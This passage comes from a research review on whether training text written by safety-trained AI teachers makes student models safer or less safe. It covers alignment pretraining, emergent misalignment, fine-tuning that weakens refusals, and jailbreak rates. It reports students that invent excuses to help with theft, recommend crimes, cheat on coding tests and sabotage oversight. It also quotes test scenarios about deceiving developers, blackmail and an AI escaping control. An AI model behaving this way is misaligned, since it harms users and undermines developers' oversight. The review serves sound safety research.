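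The laboratories' results conflict with the experiments on moral comments over how late in training such text can still change a student's character. Moral comments introduced only at the end of pretraining protected against jailbreaks but hardly changed the students' values. Anthropic added its stories after pretraining and still saw a large change in conduct, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI from midtraining alone. The form of the text may explain the difference, since a story shows an AI making a choice while a comment only judges a page. The students and tests also differed, so the question remains open. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also studies midtraining of this kind.

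### Pictures of danger

A student may also become more cautious from text that contains no moral instruction. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on images of AI-related danger. GPT-4o-mini read abstracts of AI safety papers and wrote prompts for an image generator, asking for features such as dark lighting, warning signs and surveillance cameras. It then answered neutral questions about the images, such as "What does this image show?" The dataset contained 700 images and 4,200 question-answer pairs, and an automatic check removed leading or biased questions.

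Yang and colleagues report that this training lowered the success rate of attacks across several models and also reduced unnecessary refusals. Before the training, attacks on one student, LLaVA-1.5-7B, succeeded 68.71% of the time on average. They think repeated exposure to threatening scenes made the models more vigilant, and that this is a visual form of self-fulfilling alignment.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a model that became menacing after training on pictures of menacing AI would also have counted as a self-fulfilling effect. The result could instead come from GPT-4o-mini's answers, which taught the students to describe alarming scenes calmly and factually. The main comparisons were with the untrained models and with two other defences. None of the models in these comparisons was trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers about harmless pictures, so the comparisons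 can't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the subject matter.

The researchers also ran the whole procedure with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro as teachers, but GPT-4o-mini produced the safest students. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its short, concrete image prompts, which gave the pictures a consistent atmosphere of threat. The stronger models wrote abstract or overloaded prompts that weakened this atmosphere. So the choice of teacher changed the students' safety, but apparently because of how the teachers wrote rather than what they valued. Each teacher wrote both the image prompts and the answers, though, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

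### Could the training make models distrust their makers?

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that synthetic documents about good AI might help moderately capable models but harm very capable ones. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why. A capable model might notice that nothing else in its training data mentions these thousands of articles about admirable AI systems, and conclude that its developers invented them. It might then adopt a role familiar from fiction, that of a child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied about the world. In that role, it might deceive its developers because they had tried to make it trustworthy.

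The author prefers training data that is honest about its purpose, and cites Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out principles without making false claims about the world. In the experiments above, the argument applies more strongly to fabricated news articles and research papers, which present invented events as real, than to moral comments on real web pages or openly fictional stories.

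One commenter replied that there is no empirical evidence for the effect, and that a model with a good starting character seems less likely to resent its training than a neutral model on which developers impose values later. Developers could also tell the model that the documents are synthetic. The commenter cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which models absorbed a document's claims about equally well whether or not its source seemed reliable.

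The author answered that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that more capable models might come to treat documents about good AI the same way. The study also used about 20 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues' alignment pretraining used about 11 billion. But the author accepted that the evidence for the argument was weak and supported telling models what the documents are for.

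Another commenter questioned how a model would come to resent these documents. It would need to understand its own situation during pretraining, or remember the documents in detail and reason about them later. By then it would probably have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to single out these documents for resentment. The author thinks it might, because invented evidence about how AI systems behave misrepresents the world, unlike text written to teach mathematics.

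The improvements in small students are not evidence against this argument, since the author expects the training to work at first. Anthropic's results count slightly more against it, because its models were more capable and the benefit lasted through later training. But those models may still be below the level of awareness at which the author expects trouble.

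## When does a safe teacher produce a less safe student?

Students have often become less safe when developers used a safe teacher's text to pass on a skill or a format, even when the text contained nothing harmful. Developers use teacher text this way more often than they use it to improve safety. Moral comments and stories about good AI can make a student safer because researchers write them for that purpose.

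### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A student that already refuses harmful requests can become less safe when it is trained further, even on everyday instructions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration, using two finished assistants. The experimenters trained each assistant for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often replies scored 5.

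| Student | Before and after Alpaca | Before and after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on either the Alpaca or the Dolly dataset weakened models' refusals. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, but employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's, so the teacher's character is unlikely to be the main cause.

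More recent assistants are no more robust to fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful replies to a set of dangerous requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

They also first trained a version of each model on a large set of refusals written by GPT-4o. Those refusals lowered the rate to 0%, so here a safety-trained teacher did make its students safer. The 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6% for Llama, which kept a little of the protection, and to 67.5% for Qwen, which kept none.

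The amount of damage depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's parameters for five passes over 100 examples, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, the rate of harmful replies was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data did.

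The same text might well make a base model safer. Kissane and colleagues report average refusal rates of 48% for base models and 90% for chat models. If training on some set of chat answers gave any student a 70% refusal rate, the base model would gain 22 points and the chat model would lose 20, so the teacher's influence, t, would have opposite signs for the two students.

The evidence that the student's starting model matters is indirect, because the studies also used different data and tests. Gudibande and colleagues started from base models, which became less toxic after training on ChatGPT's conversations, while the studies of Alpaca and Dolly started from chat models. A direct test would train a base model and its chat version on the same answers and measure both models' refusals before and after training.

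A student trained from scratch, such as phi-1.5, has no learned refusals for synthetic data to erode. This erosion is therefore a problem for developers who add synthetic data after safety training. It should not affect comparisons between models pretrained on different corpora, unless their later training also differs.

### Refusals that make a student easier to jailbreak

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safe teacher's replies to harmful requests are safe training data for a student. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and used LoRA to fine-tune three smaller assistants on its replies. On a separate test of 3,150 prompts, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time.

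The teacher's students were less safe than before. The success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rise for Llama-3-8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant.

The students probably became less safe because of the replies that were not plain refusals. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's output this way. For instance, o1-mini discussed a controversial piece of history or handled a risky role-play without saying anything dangerous. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, two of the three students became safer than they had been before training. A small student may learn from the subtler replies to engage with such prompts, but not learn where o1-mini would have stopped.

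Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is forgetting, and all three students did get worse at mathematics, with Llama-3-8B's score falling from 70% to 63%. The other is that distillation magnifies the teacher's own weaknesses, but the only evidence for this is that o1-mini's failure rate was above zero. The students were also compared only with the same models before training, which doesn't show whether equally subtle replies written by human experts would have done the same harm.

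### Safe conduct may not reach new tasks

A student can copy a safe teacher well on familiar tasks and still fail on new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to operate customer-records software by imitating GPT-5.2. In one condition, GPT-5.2's instructions included safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal details or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. In the other, it received only the task. The students never saw the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions.

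The researchers used 24 of the 30 kinds of task for training and held out the other 6. They then counted how often the student's next action did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Teacher | Mismatches on new examples of the 24 training tasks | Mismatches on the 6 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 without them | 15.8% | 16.9% |

These are averages over eight runs. In a second experiment, with a simulated drone, students of safe and unsafe teachers both made small errors on familiar destinations. On new destinations, the students of safe teachers made errors about six to eight times as large.

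Slutzky and colleagues argue that safety itself is partly the cause, because the safe way to do a task changes more sharply as the task changes. For example, an agent with no rules types in a phone number whether it has nine digits or ten, but a safe agent has to stop and warn the user if it has nine.

They prove a result of this kind for a much simpler problem, in which a controller steers a mechanical system. Let Q describe the task and K(Q) the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant of K, written Lip(K), is the greatest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A larger constant generally makes a function harder to learn from examples. The safe controller must also cope with the worst disturbance up to a fixed size. Under some technical conditions,

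Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ is how strongly the system's state carries over from one moment to the next, ‖B‖ is how strongly the controller can influence it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when control effort is penalized less. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is high when the most persistent direction of movement is also the easiest to control and has the smallest control penalty.

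One set of their simulations used ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, which makes the multiplier 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller's constant is at least 4.9 times the other controller's. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, the theorem guarantees only that it is at least 0.8 times the other's, which doesn't show that safety is harder. In the simulations, though, the safe controller's constant was consistently larger.

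A linear control problem is very different from a language model, and the experiment with GPT-5.2 has two limits. Both teachers were the same safety-trained model with different instructions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of safety training. It also measured mismatches rather than harm, counting a misplaced click as much as a missing warning. The student of the rule-following teacher may still have warned users more often on new tasks than the other student, whose teacher had no rules about warnings. The result shows that safe conduct is harder to copy, which is a reason to expect less benefit from a safe teacher, but it doesn't show that such a teacher makes a student less safe.

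### Reasoning without the refusals

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often make small ones by fine-tuning an existing assistant on a stronger model's reasoning about mathematics, science and code. They choose this text to teach those skills, so it may contain no refusals.

The resulting students often comply with more harmful requests. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports HarmBench scores, where lower is safer, of 14.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 36.8 for OpenThinker-7B, a model trained on such reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared a range of reasoning models with the models they were built from. On 313 harmful prompts, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60–95% of the time. The threshold for harm was fairly low, at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

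In many of these cases, the model's reasoning included an innocent explanation for the request that the user had never given. For example, when a user asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

The excuses don't seem to come from a teacher. Yong and Bach searched the training data of s1.1, a public reasoning model, for the most common excuses, such as "maybe the user", and found none. UniReason, trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, had the same problem. Training for reasoning apparently weakens refusals whether or not the model learns from a teacher.

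Other results are milder or mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were only 2.17% less accurate than their originals at identifying risky content. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models produced stereotypes in 10.5% of cases on harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary assistants. But in one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for ordinary assistants. So the same training can make a student less safe in some respects and safer in others.

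An obvious remedy is to include the teacher's safe replies to harmful requests in the student's training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each used 1,000 safe replies and 100 answers to harmless questions.

| Safety text added | Average success of attacks | Harmless requests refused |
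|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own safe replies | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's replies under strict instructions to refuse at once | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Replies with short reasoning by GPT-4o | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| A fixed refusal with no reasoning | 63.3% | 10.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's own replies helped only modestly, even though a filter had judged them safe. The researchers traced much of the problem to a habit they call weak vacillation. In these replies, DeepSeek-R1 firmly rejects the request for a bomb recipe but wonders whether to adopt the character the jailbreak prompt demands. The filter let such replies through, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. In a smaller comparison, removing these and the other risky replies reduced attack success from 45% to 21%.

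The fixed refusal didn't make this student safer, and it made the student refuse more harmless requests. A student that normally reasons before answering apparently needs examples of the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that distilled models may write what looks like deliberation without it functioning as deliberation. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the decision to refuse depended largely on the first sentence of the reasoning.

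### Harmful text written on request

A safety-trained teacher may also write harmful training data because a developer asks for it. Training a student on that data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

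In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the resulting datasets and tested them with 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned answers.

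After training on wrong car advice, one copy told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Wrong advice in every field had a similar effect, and subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Correct advice did not cause misalignment.

GPT-4o wrote both the good and the bad advice, so its character can't explain the difference. In the additive model, the difference is an effect of content, like r, and not of the teacher, t. A version of the student without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. The experiment does show that GPT-4o's safety training didn't stop it from writing thousands of pieces of bad medical and legal advice. In the phantom transfer experiments, GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, which suggests that teachers have limits, though perhaps only for extreme content.

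The effect is large in some students and absent in others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often avoided the misalignment.

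Mixing harmful data with ordinary data also seems to reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an even mix of ordinary chat and bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. A few bad answers in a large synthetic corpus would therefore probably have little effect, though none of these experiments involved pretraining.

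A teacher's faults, such as flattering users or cheating on coding tests, could also enter the data even if no one asks for them. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned. An ordinary synthetic dataset might be more likely to contain this kind of cheating than wrong medical advice, which few developers would request.

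### When does the student become safer instead?

Whether the student becomes more or less safe depends mainly on how well it already refuses and on whether the training text shows clear refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students learned from it without becoming over-cautious. In this method, the student writes the replies and the teacher corrects them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety when a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained on safety data from Qwen3-8B, though the student's reasoning got somewhat worse.

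Training on a dataset labelled as safety data does not always make a student safer. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several safety-oriented reasoning datasets on the same student. STAR-1 made it safer, while SafeChain and R2D-R1 had little effect on its safety or reduced it.

| Student before training | Text | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | ChatGPT conversations | Less toxic |
| Safety-trained assistant | Everyday instructions or reasoning, without refusals | Many more harmful requests succeed |
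| Safety-trained assistant | A mixture of plain refusals and subtler replies to jailbreaks | More jailbreaks succeed in two of three students |
| Safety-trained assistant | Plain refusals only | Two of three students safer |
| Reasoning model with weak refusals | Short reasoning that ends in a refusal | Far fewer attacks succeed |
| Safety-trained assistant | Bad advice written on request | Some models misbehave on unrelated subjects |

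### A misaligned persona or a weaker habit of refusing?

The safety losses from harmless data look more like a weakened habit of refusing. Guo and colleagues examined the activations of a Llama model after training on its 100 harmless examples. The signal for refusing still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but the signal for complying now grew larger. Starting the model's reply with "I'm sorry" cut its rate of harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%.

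They also copied activations from the model's earlier, safer version into the later version's last layer, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word.

Reasoning models also still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked the models to label the prompts instead of answering them, the models labelled 95–99% of the prompts unsafe. Including 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training data kept one student's refusal rate above 95%. Yong and Bach describe the weakened models as having a "more compliant persona". This description is fair because refusals are one part of a persona, but helping someone who asks how to steal is different from recommending theft to someone who only wanted money.

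Emergent misalignment is more likely to be a change of character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components, and found one component they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

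A student's quick recovery doesn't show whether its character changed or it only lost a habit. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 harmless examples, so a change of character can be as easy to reverse as a lost habit. Asking the student questions that contain no harmful request is more informative. Students trained on GPT-4o's correct advice stayed aligned on the 44 test prompts, many of which were of this kind, which suggests that harmless text from a safety-trained teacher doesn't normally produce a malicious character.

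Small changes on such tests are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that models trained on harmless aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on crude toilet-related preferences did so 4.5% of the time. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. A few alarming answers from a student may therefore be an effect of unusual training data rather than a sign of a misaligned persona.

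Most of the studies of harmless fine-tuning measured little besides refusals, so they don't show whether the rest of the student's persona changed.

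## What do the experiments on AI-risk text show once their teachers are considered?

The best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on different amounts of text about AI. Language models wrote all the added documents, so comparing the pretrained models with one trained on ordinary web text does not separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of the teachers that wrote them.

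### The models and the test

Tice and colleagues trained four main versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever people had written there about AI.
- The filtered model read the same text without the pages that a blocklist had flagged. Repeats of other pages filled the gap.
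- The misalignment model read the unfiltered text and about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- The alignment model read the unfiltered text and the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar situations and chooses the aligned action.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text at each stage. All four models then had the same post-training.

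The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either train it to adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is how often a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and the order of the options.

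Of these questions, 2,671 draw on blog posts, essays, podcasts and the scenario *AI 2027*. For each of these "article" questions, the teachers wrote about 2,800 documents for the misalignment model and as many for the alignment model. The other 1,503 questions draw on a textbook, and the teachers wrote nothing about them. A change in the student's answers to the textbook questions therefore means it has generalised beyond the situations in its documents.

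Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received synthetic documents only late in training. Some received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Others received the same 500 million tokens in an extra stage after midtraining, along with 500 million tokens of repeated midtraining text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained results are for prompts that did not specify what kind of assistant the model was.

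| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misalignment documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
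| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Alignment documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models is the least confounded evidence that AI-risk text increases misalignment, because neither model was trained on the synthetic documents. Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate by 14 percentage points on article questions and 18 on textbook questions. Post-training reduced these gaps to 4 and 5 points.

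Even this comparison is imperfect, because the blocklist removed any page that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or large language models. It therefore also removed neutral writing about AI and probably many chatbot conversations that people had pasted onto the web. It removed some odd pages too, such as a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course and includes a guest's claim that humans would be in genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species.

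### Who were the teachers?

The main text lists six teachers: Olmo3-32B-Think, Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct, NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, Apriel-1.6-15B-Thinker, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An appendix on how the documents were made lists only the last two, and a caption beside the prompt lists GPT-5 Nano instead of GPT-5 Mini.

The appendix may list fewer teachers because it describes only the midtraining documents. It gives a cost of about $500 for roughly 1 billion tokens, which matches the combined size of the midtraining documents for the two kinds of model, while the whole set came to about 11 billion. In that case, the models trained on documents late learned from two commercial teachers, while those trained on documents throughout learned mostly from a wider mixture. The comparison between early and late documents would then change the teachers as well as the timing. This is a guess,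 and the paper doesn't report how much each teacher wrote.

All six teachers are finished assistants or reasoning models, and each has very probably had some safety training, though surely not the same amount. They wrote training text for both the misalignment and the alignment models. The unfiltered model was not trained on any of this text, and no model was trained on text the teachers wrote about an unrelated subject.

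The two kinds of synthetic document can be compared fairly safely because they have the same teachers, forms, situations and amounts, and differ in what the AI decides to do.

### Evidence that content matters more than the teacher

Adding 500 million tokens of misalignment documents after midtraining raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 74%, while adding alignment documents from the same teachers at that stage lowered it to 1%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a teacher's good character outweighs its subject matter. If the teachers' influence was protective, the content of the misalignment documents must have been more harmful than the 29-point rise suggests.

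The increase on textbook questions, from 40% to 68%, makes it unlikely that the students merely memorised answers. Post-training weakened the effect, but the models with late misalignment documents still scored about 10 points above the unfiltered model on article questions.

The AI's choices in the documents seem to have mattered more than how dark the subject was. A science fiction passage from the alignment set describes an AI that has escaped human control and simulates a pre-emptive attack on its makers, then decides to reflect on its purpose instead. In a lecture transcript from the same set, an AI that has already copied itself to outside servers turns down a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly to protect its own autonomy. Both documents count as AI-risk text on a broad definition, since they describe AI systems that have escaped oversight. Yet training on such documents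 made the students choose the aligned action far more often.

A side experiment with fiction is also evidence against the idea that any text by a well-behaved model will align its student. Tice and colleagues tried two other sets of documents in midtraining. One set (881 million tokens) inserted friendly AI characters into old novels, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other (346 million tokens) contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the usual alignment documents at making an "AI assistant" choose well. The stories about the invented being helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was that being.

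A language model presumably rewrote these stories, though the paper doesn't name one. If that model's character had passed to the student regardless of content, 881 million tokens should have been more than enough to transfer it. Tice and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failure, both about content. Much of a story's text is scenery and plot, and a small model may be unable to apply lessons from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a choice about shutdown codes.

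Personality scores also changed little. The base models scored about the same on a questionnaire covering five broad traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. The alignment documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. A teacher that passed on its whole persona would probably have changed these scores more, though the questionnaire may not be very sensitive in such small models. The filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on the dark traits, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it was close to guessing because its training data contained so little about AI.

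### A result that could point to the teachers

The results change after post-training for the model that read misalignment documents throughout. Despite having read billions of extra tokens about misbehaving AI, it chose the misaligned action on 27% of article questions, compared with 31% for the filtered model, which had read almost nothing about AI, and 35% for the unfiltered model.

The result held when Tice and colleagues repeated the test with system prompts calling the model an AI assistant, a helpful one, or a helpful, honest and harmless one. With these prompts, the model led the unfiltered model by 13 to 16 points on article questions and 17 to 21 points on textbook questions. The model wasn't simply better at understanding questions, since it averaged 46% on a set of seven ability tests, slightly below the unfiltered model's 49%.

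A protective teacher could explain the result. During pretraining, the student would have absorbed its teachers' careful manner along with their stories about bad AI. Post-training on assistants' answers would then have brought out that manner, as it did with the moral comments in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Two of the teachers were OLMo 3 models, and the students' post-training used OLMo 3's published data, so those teachers plausibly resemble the post-training data somewhat.

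In base models that were trained on documents throughout, the misalignment documents raised the misalignment rate on article questions by 6 points, while the alignment documents lowered it by 36. This difference also fits a protective influence common to both sets, which would weaken the harm from the misalignment documents and add to the benefit of the alignment documents.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of any such influence. Suppose that misaligned and aligned content push the student equally hard in opposite directions. The average of the two students' rates, minus the unfiltered model's rate, then measures whatever the two sets of documents have in common. For post-trained models on article questions, it comes out as follows:

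| When the students read the documents | Average of the two students | Difference from the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 20% | −15 points |
| In midtraining only | 34% | about 0 |
| After midtraining | 30% | −4 points |

On this assumption, the documents had a large shared influence where there were 5.5 billion tokens of them, but little where there were 500 million. That would make sense if it takes a great deal of text to pass on a teacher's character. It fits less well with the phantom transfer experiments, where the effect depended on the share of biased answers rather than their number. The teachers wrote half of the text in the extra stage after midtraining, but only 1% of the text for the models trained on the documents throughout.

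The assumption of equal and opposite content is also doubtful. When Tice and colleagues collected documents to test their blocklist, they found few examples of natural text about well-behaved AI. The web already contains plenty of stories about bad AI, so another 5 billion tokens of them may teach a student little, whereas text about good AI is mostly new to it. This would produce the same lopsided result without any influence from the teachers. Even if the two sets share an influence, it need not be the teachers' character, because the sets also share a subject, a format and a close relation to the test.

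### Other explanations for the 27%

Tice and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which extra examples of undesirable behaviour early in training made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. On this view, a student trained on thousands of accounts of deception forms a clear concept of it, which post-training can then counteract. This would explain why the documents helped only the student trained on them from the start.

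One weakness of this account is that the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, so the training did little to target deception or power-seeking. The student would have had to connect a general lesson about being harmless with the specific bad behavior described in its documents. It may have done so, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

A related possibility is that the student had just learned more about the topic. Even a misalignment document discusses the aligned choice, because the teachers had to explain why the AI rejected the other option. A student trained on 2,800 discussions of the same dilemma should easily identify which option a good assistant would pick, and post-training then teaches it to act as a good assistant. The unfiltered model may be as disposed to act as a good assistant but make more mistakes about which option that is.

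The test's format could also have inflated the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices. Small models often choose whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues reverse the order of the options to cancel this out, but a model that answers by position then picks the misaligned action half the time, whatever its values. Suppose a model answers half of the questions by position and chooses the misaligned action on 20% of the rest. Its measured rate is 35% rather than 20%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of all their models, both before and after post-training. The paper doesn't estimate how much this raised its rate.

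Some differences between the models may also be due to chance. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and their error bars show only how much the score varies between prompts. Chance matters most for the models trained on documents throughout, because each had its own pretraining run. The models trained on documents late started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so their results are more trustworthy. Those results show no benefit from misalignment documents.

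The training record is a reason not to read too much into the 27%. This model's rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8 billion tokens), although the proportion of misalignment documents in its training data hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation and found no obvious error in their setup. A steady supply of teacher-written text can't easily explain a sudden fall. The students also first practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the fall may be related to the format.

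The differences between the post-trained models lasted, whatever their cause. The rates generally stayed the same when Tice and colleagues trained the models further on 1.9 million conversations about coding and multiple-choice questions. However, the alignment documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models gave malicious answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

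The post-training data also make a teacher effect harder to see. They included about 302,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, so after this stage even the unfiltered model had learned from a safety-trained teacher.

### Claude wrote the questions

Claude Opus 4.5, which is also safety-trained, wrote each question, both options, and the label saying which option is aligned. A student might therefore score well because it recognises how a model like Claude phrases the right answer.

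In many of the published examples, the aligned option concedes a drawback with words such as "even though", while the misaligned option comes with an excuse that begins with "since". A student that had picked up an assistant's habit of acknowledging trade-offs might prefer the aligned option for its wording alone, even if it had no tendency to avoid deception. The teacher would then have influenced the student's style but not its conduct.

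Claude also supplied material for the training documents. For each article question, the teachers received the question, the action taken, the action not taken and a list of topics, all from Claude, and were told not to copy the options word for word. Students of both sets were therefore trained on millions of paraphrases of Claude's ideas before they were tested on Claude's questions, while the unfiltered model was not.

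Tice and colleagues checked the answers with GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the labels are clear and that two companies' models agree on them. It also shows that a capable model can easily give the expected answer in either role, so a low rate of misaligned answers is weak evidence about what a model would do.

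A few labels are debatable. In one question, an AI has information that would help to solve a safety-critical problem but can share it only through an unauthorised channel. Claude labelled sharing the information as aligned and staying within the AI's assigned role as misaligned. In another, a medical AI knows of a treatment that it believes is better but is outside its authorised scope, and Claude labelled staying within the AI's role as aligned. Both labels are defensible, but they are judgements about when to follow rules, and a student trained on data from similar models may be more likely to make the same ones.

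This problem affects comparisons with the unfiltered model more than the comparison between the two kinds of document. A student that had learned the style of Claude's good answers could use it to pick or avoid them, and the students trained on late misalignment documents mostly avoided them.

### OpenAI repeats the test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents and another on 230,000 misalignment documents, with about 340 million tokens in each set, and kept a third as a baseline. It then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions. None had safety training, so no later step was meant to correct their behaviour.

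On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the student of alignment documents did best, the baseline came second and the student of misalignment documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models usually chose the aligned action. This replicates the effect of the documents' content in a more capable student, at least on questions close to that content.

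The order did not hold on seven tests in which the model wrote free-form replies. These included a blackmail scenario, dilemmas about people's long-term well-being, and real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to bring out deception. Both students did at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail and well-being tests. The student of alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, while the student of misalignment documents did better on the well-being dilemmas.

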